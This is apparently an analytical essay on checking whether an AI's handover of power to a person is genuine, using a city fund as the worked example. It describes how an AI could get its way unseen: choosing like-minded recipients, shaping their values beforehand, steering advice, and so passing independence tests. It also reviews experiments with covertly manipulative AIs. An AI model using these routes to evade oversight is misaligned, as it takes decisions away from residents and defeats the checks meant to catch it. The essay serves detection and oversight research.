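Shutdown instructability can't show that a handover was real. An AI could choose every project itself and still meet all three conditions, as long as it would stop when asked and the city did better with it than without it. So could an AI that only has standby control over a resident who happens to agree with it. Carey and Everitt don't claim that it can show this, since they aim to make AI systems safe to correct.

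Their approach also requires more knowledge of what is good for people. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true values, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could write those values down could instead build an AI to pursue them. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human. The independence test requires predicting what would happen if the AI wanted something else, but it doesn't require knowing what is good for the resident, so it is more useful for choices like the hospital and the road, where reasonable people disagree about which result is better. When nearly everyone agrees on which result is good, as in an emergency, it matters less who decides. Neither approach deals with values that the AI shaped before the handover.

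It therefore seems best to check a handover using the strict definition of dependence with a few exceptions, rather than exempting everything that passes through the resident's judgment. A city could exempt offers that the resident can refuse without ending up worse off than if the AI had not been involved, as long as the AI can't outbid everyone else. It could allow for courtesy in the bound it sets. Advice needs no exemption if the AI would have given the same advice regardless of what it wanted, and the city can encourage this by fixing in advance which topics every briefing must cover. If bridges are on the list, the AI has to report the failing bridge even when it wants the hospital.

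## How an AI can get its way without controlling anyone

A city could enforce all these rules from the day of the handover and still get the project the AI wanted, because the AI may have chosen a recipient who already agreed with it. The independence test doesn't detect this, because it changes the AI's preferences only after the AI has chosen the recipient.

### Choosing someone who already agrees

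Suppose the AI can give either of two people the right to spend the fund. One cares about hospitals above all and would always build one, and the other feels the same way about roads. The AI wants a hospital, so it picks the first person. It never contacts that person again, and they build a hospital.

This recipient would still build a hospital if the AI came to prefer the road, so they pass even the strict form of the independence test. They also pass the own-values test, because they would build a road if they came to care more about roads. Both results are correct, since the recipient does decide. But the city gets a hospital because the AI wanted one when it chose the recipient.

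A record of many such handovers would look like control. Suppose many cities do this, and half of their AIs start out wanting a hospital and half a road. Each AI keeps its preference after the handover with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches to the other project. The recipients always build what their AI wanted at the start, so the project matches the AI's later preference 90 percent of the time. If a lottery had picked the recipients, the two would match 50 percent of the time. The 40-percentage-point difference comes entirely from how the AIs chose the recipients, because changing an AI's later preference would not change any project in either case.

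The 90 percent figure understates how well the AIs do, because they always get what they wanted when they chose. In the other 10 percent of cases, an AI has since changed its mind and can no longer do anything about it.

An AI could instead pick an obedient candidate, who would build whatever the AI later wanted. The result would then match the AI's wishes 100 percent of the time rather than 90, but the candidate would fail the independence test. If the city accepted only recipients who pass, the AI would switch to the like-minded candidate and still get what it wants except in the one case in ten when it changes its mind. An AI with more stable preferences gives up less by choosing a recipient who passes.

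Political scientists have long studied a similar choice. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) contrasts selecting good types of politician with sanctioning poor performance. Voters can threaten to remove politicians who ignore them, or they can elect people who would do what the voters want anyway. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) argues that selection is possible when voters and representatives have similar objectives, and efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly. An AI that can't watch or punish the recipient of a fund therefore has good reason to rely on selection. Selection is attractive in a democracy because voters are supposed to get their way, but here the AI is in the voters' position, so selection would help the AI get its way.

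Selection becomes easier to detect if the AI can choose again. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model voters who watch how an officeholder performs and decide whether to replace them. Some politicians always make an effort, while opportunists may shirk. Good long-run results are always attainable, even where incentives never fully discipline the opportunists, because voters can select politicians who always make an effort. An AI that could dismiss recipients might keep replacing them until it found one who agreed with it. If it then came to prefer the road, it would dismiss the hospital enthusiast and appoint the other candidate. A test that kept the same recipient throughout would miss this, so the city should allow the recipient to be replaced after the handover and check whether the project changes.

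### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains that Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. How often you succeed depends on both. Power depends on how much opposition you could overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

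After the handover, the AIs that chose like-minded recipients have a luck of 0.9 and a decisiveness of zero. An AI whose recipient obeys it when it speaks, and tosses a coin when it stays silent, has a luck of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 0.5. This AI succeeds slightly more often, but more importantly, it can change what its recipient does.

Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, defines power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all possible worlds that differ only in what other people prefer. The independence test varies the AI's preferences instead, but both give the same result for the like-minded recipient. If that person had preferred roads, an AI that wanted a hospital could not have changed the outcome after the handover, so it has no power over the fund by Dowding's definition either.

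Selck and Steunenberg (2004) applied the distinction to the European Parliament in *Between Power and Luck*. They compared what the Parliament wanted from legislation with what it got, and asked whether any match came from its own power or from having a position similar to those of other EU institutions. They found evidence of both, and found that the Parliament was rather influential under a procedure called co-decision.

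Dowding also argues that luck can be systematic. Owners of capital, for example, often get the policies they want without having to act, because of how elections and the economy work. He says that if they were only lucky, they couldn't respond when someone challenged their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that a single match between someone's interests and the outcome may be luck, like winning a lottery, but a match that persists needs an explanation. The explanation is often power that someone used earlier, or used to shape what other people believe their own interests are.

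Their objection fits the AI that selects its recipient, because its luck after the handover results from the power it had before. Barry's terms correctly describe the AI's present position, since it could not redirect the fund now. But suppose the same AI hands over fifty funds in fifty cities, each to someone keen to build a hospital. It controls none of the recipients, yet all fifty cities get a hospital because the AI wanted one.

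### Values shaped before the handover

If the AI can't find a like-minded candidate, it may be able to create one. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a student called Beth whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends and spend all her time studying. The professor can't persuade her, so he or she has neuroscientists secretly alter Beth to care more about school. Beth is surprised that she would now rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays to study.

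An AI with a year before the handover could try something slower, such as turning every conversation with the future recipient to sick relatives. If this worked, the recipient would pass both tests, because their use of the fund would depend on the values they held at the handover, and the AI's later preferences would not affect it.

Gerald Dworkin tries to exclude such cases by requiring procedural independence, which means that no outside influence has made a person's reflection alien to them. This requirement is hard to apply because manipulation may also have shaped the judgment people use to examine their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress, in which each judgment needs a further judgment to confirm it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and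 Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later stopped requiring that people identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask themselves whether they do. Beth can ask herself this, and her altered values lead her to answer yes.

John Christman and Alfred Mele proposed historical accounts, on which a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to be the way they are. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes two of Mele's cases that support this. Chuck deliberately made himself crueller when he was young, and now enjoys killing people. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. The next day she reflects on her new desire to kill a neighbour, finds that it fits her values, and kills him. Chuck and Sally now think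 in much the same way and differ in how they came to do so, but many people judge that only Chuck is responsible for killing.

Harry Frankfurt disagreed, holding that how freely a person acts does not depend on what brought about the conditions that led to the choice. If he is right, a recipient whom the AI spent a year shaping decides as freely as anyone else. But his claim is about the recipient's freedom, and he could hold it and still agree that the city would have got the road if the AI had wanted one.

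Derk Pereboom devised a series of four cases to show how hard it is to draw a line between manipulation and ordinary life. In all four, Professor Plum decides to kill someone called White out of self-interest. The cases differ in where his selfishness comes from:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes him think more selfishly.
2. They programmed him in advance to behave as they intend.
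3. He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to think this way.
4. He acquired the same tendencies with no manipulators involved, in a world where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters for responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last. Michael McKenna runs the argument in the other direction, saying that an open-minded person should be undecided about the last case and therefore about the first.

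A city trying to decide when an AI's conversations turned from education into manipulation would face the same difficulty. It is easier to say whose wishes mattered. Plum would have acted differently in the first two cases if the neuroscientists had wanted something else, but in the fourth case there is nobody whose wishes we could imagine being different.

De Marco and Cyr also discuss Natalie, who undergoes the same change as Sally because of a strange electromagnetic storm. If a storm made a recipient enthusiastic about hospitals, we might doubt that their values were really their own, but the AI would have had nothing to do with it.

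*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) distinguishes "online" manipulators from those who have finished their work. An online manipulator watches the victim afterwards, is ready to step in if the victim strays, and would probably succeed. This resembles standby control. But even if Sally's manipulators had died the moment they finished operating on her, she would seem no freer.

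The independence test can detect an AI that manipulates people while it is still running, but not one that manipulated them before it was deleted. Suppose the city deletes the AI at the moment of the handover. Deletion is the surest way to pass the test, because the AI then has no later preferences for anything to depend on. But a recipient who spent the previous year talking to the AI will still build the hospital.

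### Agreement that the AI did not bring about

A city would also be wrong to treat all agreement between the AI and a recipient as suspicious. They may have reached the same view from the same evidence, such as the traffic figures. They may also agree because of the range of cases they have to decide. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) shows that the votes of independent voters can be positively correlated simply because the set of possible situations is unbalanced.

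The AI may also agree with the recipient because the recipient influenced it. For example, it might learn from their conversations that the recipient cares about hospitals, and come to want a hospital for that reason. The order of events may not reveal this, because an AI that predicts people well might come to prefer the hospital in March, before the recipient signs for it in April. If the city penalized the AI for agreeing with recipients, it would discourage the AI from learning what residents want.

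The table shows what causes what in each case, with arrows pointing from cause to effect. The last column shows how much the probability of a hospital changes when an intervention after the handover switches the AI's preference from the road to the hospital.

| Case | Causal arrows | Change in the probability of a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | AI's later preference → advice → project | 0.8 |
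| Selection | AI's earlier preference → choice of recipient → project; AI's earlier preference → AI's later preference | 0 |
| Earlier shaping | AI's earlier preference → recipient's values → project; AI's earlier preference → AI's later preference | 0 |
| Shared evidence | Traffic figures → project; traffic figures → AI's later preference | 0 |
| AI follows the recipient | Recipient's values → project; recipient's values → AI's later preference | 0 |

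All five cases can produce exactly the same record. Suppose each project is equally common overall. In the steering case, the recipient does what the AI wants 80 percent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. In the selection and shaping cases, the recipient always builds what the AI first wanted, and the AI keeps that preference 90 percent of the time. In one of the last two cases, the recipient always follows the traffic figures, which the AI misreads one time in ten. In the other, the recipient always follows their own values, and the AI misreads the recipient one time in ten.

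In all five cases, the AI prefers the hospital and gets it 45 percent of the time, prefers the road and gets it 45 percent of the time, and fails to get the project it prefers the other 10 percent. The AI's later preference and the project therefore agree 90 percent of the time, have a correlation of 0.8, and share 0.53 bits of information. No statistic that uses only these two variables can distinguish the five cases.

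A long dispute about American democracy shows that the problem can persist even with much richer data. The political scientist Martin Gilens compared 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 with each one's support among people with low, middle and high incomes. He concluded that when these groups disagree, policy follows the affluent and largely ignores everyone else. Peter Enns suggested in 2015 that people on middle incomes don't rebel because policy usually matches their preferences. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), stressing the difference between influence over policy and agreement with it. He and Benjamin Page had written that ordinary citizens often win, but that they may be "coincident beneficiaries" of the victory and not its cause.

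Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, challenged the evidence that the affluent have more influence. Middle-income and affluent support for the policies has a correlation of 0.94, so Gilens separated the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this restriction distorts the results through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. When he simulated 1,000 datasets in which low-income and affluent people had exactly equal influence, Gilens's method still estimated no influence for low-income people and a large influence for the affluent.

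Enns then corrected this distortion and simulated three different political systems. The estimates below measure how strongly policy appears to respond to each group:

| Who really influences policy in the simulation | Estimate for low-income people | Estimate for affluent people |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only affluent people | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only low-income people | 0.31 | 0.31 |

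The three systems look almost the same. Enns therefore claims only that we can't tell from these data whose preferences policy follows, and doesn't claim to have shown that it responds to people with low incomes.

Gilens had already answered similar doubts from Omar Bashir. In *Simulating representation*, he argued that the margins of error were small enough to distinguish the tiny influence of average citizens from the large influence of the well-off. Two thousand random resamples of the data gave nearly identical margins. The resampling is good evidence that the estimates are stable if the statistical model is right, but it can't show that the model is right. Enns finds that the results depend on how much measurement error one assumes the groups' poll figures share, and nobody knows the true amount.

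A city that studies only the record of an AI's preferences and a recipient's decisions is in a weaker position than either researcher, so it needs an intervention.

### Intervening before the AI chooses

The natural way to detect selection is to set the AI's preference before it chooses the recipient. An AI made to want the hospital picks the hospital enthusiast, and one made to want the road picks the road enthusiast. Changing the preference from the hospital to the road therefore changes the probability of a hospital from 1 to 0, whereas changing it after the handover had no effect. Setting the preference before the year of conversations detects shaping in the same way. This method gives no false positive when the AI and the recipient merely read the same figures, or when the AI follows the recipient, because the AI's preference then has no effect on the project at any stage.

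Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias use a similar idea to decide who is the source of an action. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick describe Deery and Nahmias's main example, adapted from Mele. Danny finds a wallet, thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny does the same, but a goddess called Diana created him thirty years earlier so that he would. If Diana had wanted something else, she would have made him differently.

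Deery and Nahmias say that the source of an action is whichever cause is most dependably connected to it. If a police officer appeared, Manny might not keep the money even though he had decided to. Diana would have foreseen the officer and arranged things so that Manny kept the money anyway. They conclude that Diana is the source of Manny's theft, while Danny is the source of his own.

Tierney and Glick object that a connection can be dependable in two ways. They imagine a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The boss's decision is more stable, because it would lead to the murder in a wider range of circumstances. The assassin's decision is more reliable in that it settles more of the details, such as the day and the method. Neither decision is more dependable in both ways, so the theory doesn't determine which is the source.

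An AI that chooses who receives power is much like a boss who hires an assassin and leaves the details to him. Suppose the AI wants a city to have a hospital, so it gives power to someone eager to build one. If that person fell ill, the AI would look for another. The AI determines that there will be a hospital, and the recipient decides everything else about it, including where it goes and how many beds it has. So it is more useful for the city to ask how much the AI affected a particular decision than to look for a single source of the outcome.

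Selection and steering can also occur together. Suppose recipients follow their own leaning 80 percent of the time, and sign for whatever the AI then wants the other 20 percent. The AI picks someone who leans its way. The table gives the probability of a hospital when separate interventions set the AI's preference at the time of the choice and after the handover:

| When choosing, the AI preferred | Later prefers the hospital | Later prefers the road |
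|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 100% | 80% |
| Road | 20% | 0% |

Only the later preference changes along a row, so steering causes the difference of 20 percentage points. Only the earlier preference changes down a column, so selection causes the difference of 80 points. Setting the preference before the choice and keeping it there would change the probability by the full 100 points, but wouldn't show how much was due to steering and how much to selection.

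The two effects add up here because every recipient is equally easy to steer, which won't always be true. An AI that wants the road might find no road enthusiasts and pick an obedient person instead. It could then steer its recipient more than an AI that wanted the hospital could. In that case, the city would need all four figures. To separate selection from shaping, the city would need to intervene again after the AI had chosen the recipient but before the AI had started to influence their values.

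The intervention should come before the AI first had a chance to affect who would receive the power or what that person would value. That chance may have come early, since the AI may have drawn up the list of candidates or spent years advising the schools that educated them. The right point is easy to find for an AI that joined the city's staff last year, but it would be much harder for one that most residents had talked to since childhood.

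Even an intervention at the right time gives a low figure for shaping that was unlikely to work but did. De Marco and Cyr describe an unskilled surgeon who tries to turn a kind woman into a killer and succeeds by pure luck, then fails with everyone else. Suppose an AI's attempts to create hospital enthusiasts work on one person in a hundred. Making the AI want a hospital would raise the probability of a hospital project by at most 0.01, so the AI would pass under almost any bound. But for the one person on whom the attempt worked, the AI's preference did decide the project, and the strict form of the test would count that.

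An AI can influence people's values in ways that don't depend on what it wants. For example, an AI that talked about illness with everyone, whatever project it preferred, might turn a recipient towards hospitals. Changing the AI's preferences would have no effect at any stage, which is the correct result because the AI isn't using the recipient to get its way. But a city that worries about AI systems changing people's values at all would also have to vary what the AI does.

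### Whether every gift reflects the giver's wishes

One might object that the earlier intervention sets a standard no gift could meet, because human givers also choose recipients for their own reasons. A woman may leave her house to the one child who will keep it in the family, and a charity may give doctors money to treat patients. If the woman or the charity had wanted something else, they would have chosen someone else. Yet it seems absurd to say that the child doesn't really own the house or that the doctors don't really control the money.

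Philosophers make a similar point about parents. *Zygote Argument Remixed* considers a couple who conceive a son intending that he do a particular thing thirty years later. It argues that their intention is irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible for doing it. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* explains that Fischer extends this view to a manipulator who designs a person at the start of life, but not to one who directly manipulates the person at the time of the action.

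The objection is right about the recipient. Someone who gets the fund because they love hospitals has as much power over it as someone who wins it in a lottery, and failing a test that starts before the choice doesn't take that power away. The failure shows that the AI used its power to decide the project before giving that power up. The later intervention tests whether the AI has given up control of the fund, and the earlier one tests whether it had already got what it wanted from the fund.

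Some gifts could meet the earlier standard. The intervention changes only what the AI wants done with the fund. If the AI always picks the most competent candidate, changing its preference from the hospital to the road wouldn't change who is most competent, so the recipient and the project would stay the same. This holds even if competent candidates tend to favour hospitals. If 70 percent of them do, the probability of a hospital is 0.7 whichever project the AI wants.

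A gift to a like-minded recipient still protects the city somewhat. If a developer retrains the AI badly a month after the handover, or someone tampers with it, the recipient will carry on building the hospital. But if the AI's preferences were already bad when it chose the recipient, the recipient will act on them, and the AI can't undo its choice even if it later wants something better.

Selection also matters more when the same giver chooses more recipients. A mother who picks an heir decides the future of one house, while other families make their own choices. An AI that chose the recipients of every public fund in a country could decide what the whole country builds, even though each recipient would be free to ignore the AI. A city or country could prevent this by having a lottery or other people choose the recipients. The AI would then have to rely on shaping or steering.

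## Estimating dependence from experiments and records

A city can measure how far an AI steers people by giving the AI a randomly chosen goal, letting people make decisions with its help, and checking whether the decisions change with the goal. No experiment appears to have tested a handover of power this way, but several have measured how people's decisions change with the goals of an AI that talks to them.

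### Assigning the AI's goal at random

The city could test this for the fund by recruiting several hundred residents and tossing a coin for each one. If the coin lands heads, the city instructs the AI to get the hospital built; if tails, the road. Every resident has the same traffic figures and the same right to sign, and the AI may advise them in any way. The city then compares how many residents in each group sign for the hospital.

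The coin toss carries out the intervention do(W = w). Neither the traffic nor a resident's values can affect how the coin lands, so on average the two groups differ only in the AI's goal. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other sign for the hospital, the estimated gap is 0.2. This measures only steering, because the AI didn't choose the residents. To include selection, the city would have to toss the coin before the AI chose anyone.

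Small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 residents in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.12, so the true gap could easily be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.32. A city that had set its bound at 0.25 couldn't tell whether residents pass. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 1,230 residents in total.

A small experiment that finds no significant difference can also be mistaken for a pass. Suppose 70 percent of residents choose the hospital whatever the AI's goal is. With 50 residents in each group, the experiment would probably find no statistically significant difference, but its margin of error would be 18 percentage points, so it couldn't rule out a gap well above a bound of 0.1. To show that residents pass, the whole range of plausible gaps must fall within the city's bound. That takes at least 160 residents in each group, and more if the observed gap isn't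 exactly zero.

### Experiments on budgets, votes and purchases

According to *Who's in Charge?*, Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that opinionated writing assistants changed the opinions people expressed when writing with them. Other studies of autocomplete suggestions found no such influence.

The experiment most like the fund example comes from Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money among four services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with an AI, and then submitted a final version. The researchers had randomly given the AI hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The largest changes came when the AI's politics were opposed to the participant's:

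| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative AI | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal AI | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In each case, a conversation moved about 8 percent of the budget. The table compares budgets before and after the conversation, so some of the change might have happened with any AI. Fisher and colleagues also compared each biased AI with the neutral one, for each party and each service. Twelve of these sixteen comparisons were statistically significant.

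All three versions of the AI, including the biased ones, used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different things. The conservative AI talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society. Nearly half of the participants asked the AI how it would divide the money.

The independence test would compare the liberal AI directly with the conservative one, which avoids having to decide what counts as neutral. An AI that seems neutral can be a poor baseline. In a second task, about unfamiliar political topics, the neutral AI moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support.

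In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did compare opposite goals. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned an AI to support one of the two leading candidates in conversations with participants. Participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more likely they were to choose a candidate when the AI supported that candidate instead of the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures are for an AI with the researchers' standard instructions.

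| Candidate | Increase in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (United States) | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

These estimates measure the gap directly, but for stated votes rather than power. When the researchers told the AI in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on Poilievre's vote fell by about 7 points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A resident reading an ordinary briefing might be less guarded.

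Other experiments vary whether the AI has an aim at all. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral AI, and others to one with a hidden incentive to promote a particular harmful option.

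In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the manipulative AI and 28 percent with the neutral one, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Giving the AI a list of established manipulation techniques made almost no further difference.

This is strong evidence that an AI's hidden aim can change people's choices, but it doesn't quite measure the gap. The AI earned full points if the participant chose its target and half points if they chose either of the other harmful options, and the percentages count choices of any of the three. A closer test would assign the target at random and check how often people chose it. It would also include good options among the targets, because an AI that steers people towards the best product still controls what they buy.

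Comparing persuasion with no persuasion can also understate dependence. Suppose 70 percent of residents choose the hospital after a neutral conversation, 80 percent after the AI argues for it, and 60 percent after the AI argues for the road. Each argument shifts the result by 10 points from the neutral conversation, but switching the AI's goal shifts it by 20. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued only for one policy on immigration and only against a higher minimum wage, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of reversing their goals.

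The largest trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is also of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who talked to GPT-4o and were contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. A resident who signs in April could therefore still be responding to a conversation in March.

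An estimate can go out of date within months. In the same trial, one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, and a version released nearly eight months later, thought to be the same size, moved them by 11.8. A city that had tested the first version would have to test again after the update.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* suggests that counting how often an AI uses manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for running a randomized trial of each version, though counting might seem easier. Its nine experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, used an AI with a covert goal. In one, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe investment fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for one of the two.

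In an experiment on questions of public policy, one group talked with an AI that was told to use manipulative tactics, and another talked with an AI that had the same kind of goal but no such instruction. About 30 percent of the AI's messages in the first group used these tactics, compared with 9 percent in the second. People in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their views or acted on them. Both groups changed their views more often than people who read slanted information cards, so the AI had an effect even when it used few of these tactics.

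### Changing what people do without changing what they think

The independence test concerns how people use power, and experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signers had to give a name and an email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

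The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Telling the AI to provide a lot of information made it better at changing opinions, as in the earlier trial, but no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, this instruction was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The two effects were almost uncorrelated, though with only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers couldn't rule out a moderate correlation.

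This may be because the two effects occur in different people. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition and raised signatures mostly among people who did. An AI could influence the fund in the same way. Suppose a resident has always slightly preferred the road but keeps putting off the decision. An AI that wants the road encourages them to sign, while one that wants the hospital lets them delay until the money goes elsewhere. The resident's opinion is the same in both cases, so a survey would find no dependence, but the AI's goal determines whether the city gets the road.

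### What an average effect can hide

Even a perfect measurement of the gap leaves open how many people the AI affects, as the two residents with rates of 0.8 and 0.6 showed for one person on different occasions. The same rates in a group of people who each decide once show where the bounds of 20 and 60 percent come from. Let h be the share who always choose the hospital, r the share who always choose the road, f the share who follow the AI, and o the share who do the opposite of what it wants. The experiment gives two equations:

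- When the AI wants the hospital, the people who choose it are those who always do and those who follow the AI, so h + f = 0.8.
- When the AI wants the road, the people who choose the hospital are those who always do and those who oppose the AI, so h + o = 0.6.

Subtracting the second from the first gives f − o = 0.2, so the share of people whose choice depends on the AI, f + o, is 0.2 + 2o.

This share is smallest when nobody opposes the AI, so that o is zero and the share is 20 percent. The 20 percent who choose the road when the AI wants the hospital either always choose the road or oppose the AI, so r + o = 0.2, and o can't exceed 0.2. The share is therefore at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.2, or 60 percent. In general, if the two rates are p and q, the share is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

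The lower bound applies to the election experiments too. Leaving aside sampling error, the 8.4-point effect on Carney's vote means at least 8.4 percent of participants would have answered differently depending on which candidate the AI supported. The share would be higher if the AI put some people off the candidate it was promoting.

In an extreme case, the average effect is zero even though every resident's choice depends on what the AI wants. Suppose half of the residents copy the AI, and the other half distrust it so much that they do the opposite. When the AI wants the hospital, the first half choose the hospital and the second half choose the road. When it wants the road, they swap. Half of all residents choose the hospital either way, so the average effect is zero, and adding more participants would not reveal a difference.

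Like the resident who followed the AI on half of all days, this group passes the average form of the test, and the AI can't use its influence unless it can tell the two halves apart. But people's attitudes are easier to learn than someone's hidden state of mind on a particular day. If the AI found out after the experiment who distrusted it, it could always get its way by telling them the opposite of what it wanted.

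The city can narrow the bounds by dividing people into groups before the experiment. If it asks residents whether they trust AI advice, it might find a gap of 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Grouping also helps in less extreme cases. In the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose half of the residents campaigned for the hospital and all choose it regardless. The rates for the other half must then be 0.6 and 0.2, so between 40 and 80 percent of that half depend on the AI. Among all residents, the range is 20 to 40 percent instead of 20 to 60.

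Repeated decisions would reveal more about a particular recipient. If the city tossed a coin to set the AI's goal for each of a resident's forty small spending decisions, a resident who always copied the AI would match its goal all forty times, and one who always opposed it would never match. But the resident might notice that the AI's goal kept changing and trust it less, which would change the dependence the city wanted to measure.

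### Records of real conversations

Records cover many more people and decisions than any experiment. *Who's in Charge?* studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the study used AI models to rate the conversations, after checking a sample of their ratings against human ones. The models rated the potential for three problems: (1) the conversation might distort the user's beliefs, (2) the user might hand over a value judgment to the AI, or (3) the user might hand over a decision or action that should express their own values.

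Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also found signs that users had already adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some people sent messages that the AI had written for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

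The researchers think that these last two figures are probably too low, because people may regret an action later without telling the AI. The figures also can't show how far users' decisions depended on what the AI wanted, because nobody varied its preferences. Suppose two people each ask the AI to write a message to their partner, and both send the message unchanged. One would have sent anything the AI wrote, while the other sent it only because it expressed exactly what they meant. The two conversations could be identical. Telling these people apart would require knowing what each would have done if the AI had favoured a different message.

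A change of model is an imperfect natural experiment, because the new model may have different leanings but other things may change at the same time. *Who's in Charge?* includes a separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of possible disempowerment rose during that period, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and the people who gave ratings may also have changed.

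A developer could avoid this problem by assigning users at random to the old model or the new one during the same weeks. The two groups would be comparable, but the models would still differ in ability as well as in preferences. The researchers call for randomized trials, interviews, and studies that follow people across many conversations.

### The shadow director test

British company law has a rule for inferring control from how people usually behave. Under the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. The law can hold shadow directors to a director's duties even if they never joined the board. Giving professional advice that the directors follow does not by itself make someone a shadow director.

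A city could apply a similar test to the AI and the resident. This has two advantages over counting how often they agree. It requires the AI to have given instructions, so it would exclude a case where the two read the same traffic figures and never communicated. It also checks for a habit of obedience, which gives the AI power over decisions that haven't come up yet.

But a habit of doing what the AI says may just be a habit of agreeing with it. Suppose the AI gives two residents fifty instructions each:

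| | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Already intended to do the same thing | 46 | 10 |
| Intended something else, but followed the instruction | 2 | 38 |
| Intended something else, and refused | 2 | 2 |
| Acted as instructed in total | 48 | 48 |

Both residents acted as instructed 96 percent of the time. But when they disagreed with the AI, the first resident gave in half the time and the second 95 percent of the time. The city could tell the two apart by having residents write down what they intend to do before they see the instruction, as Fisher and colleagues did with their participants' first budgets.

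Even then, the first resident disagreed with the AI only four times, too few to establish much. A recipient the AI chose for being like-minded might never disagree with it. The second resident's record could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the AI knows a great deal about construction and would have given the same thirty-eight corrections whatever it wanted.

The test can also miss control. An AI that is content with the resident's choices has no reason to give instructions, so the test would find no habit of obedience, even if the resident would obey when instructed. The same is true if the resident guesses what the AI wants and does it without being told.

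### Whether people notice the influence

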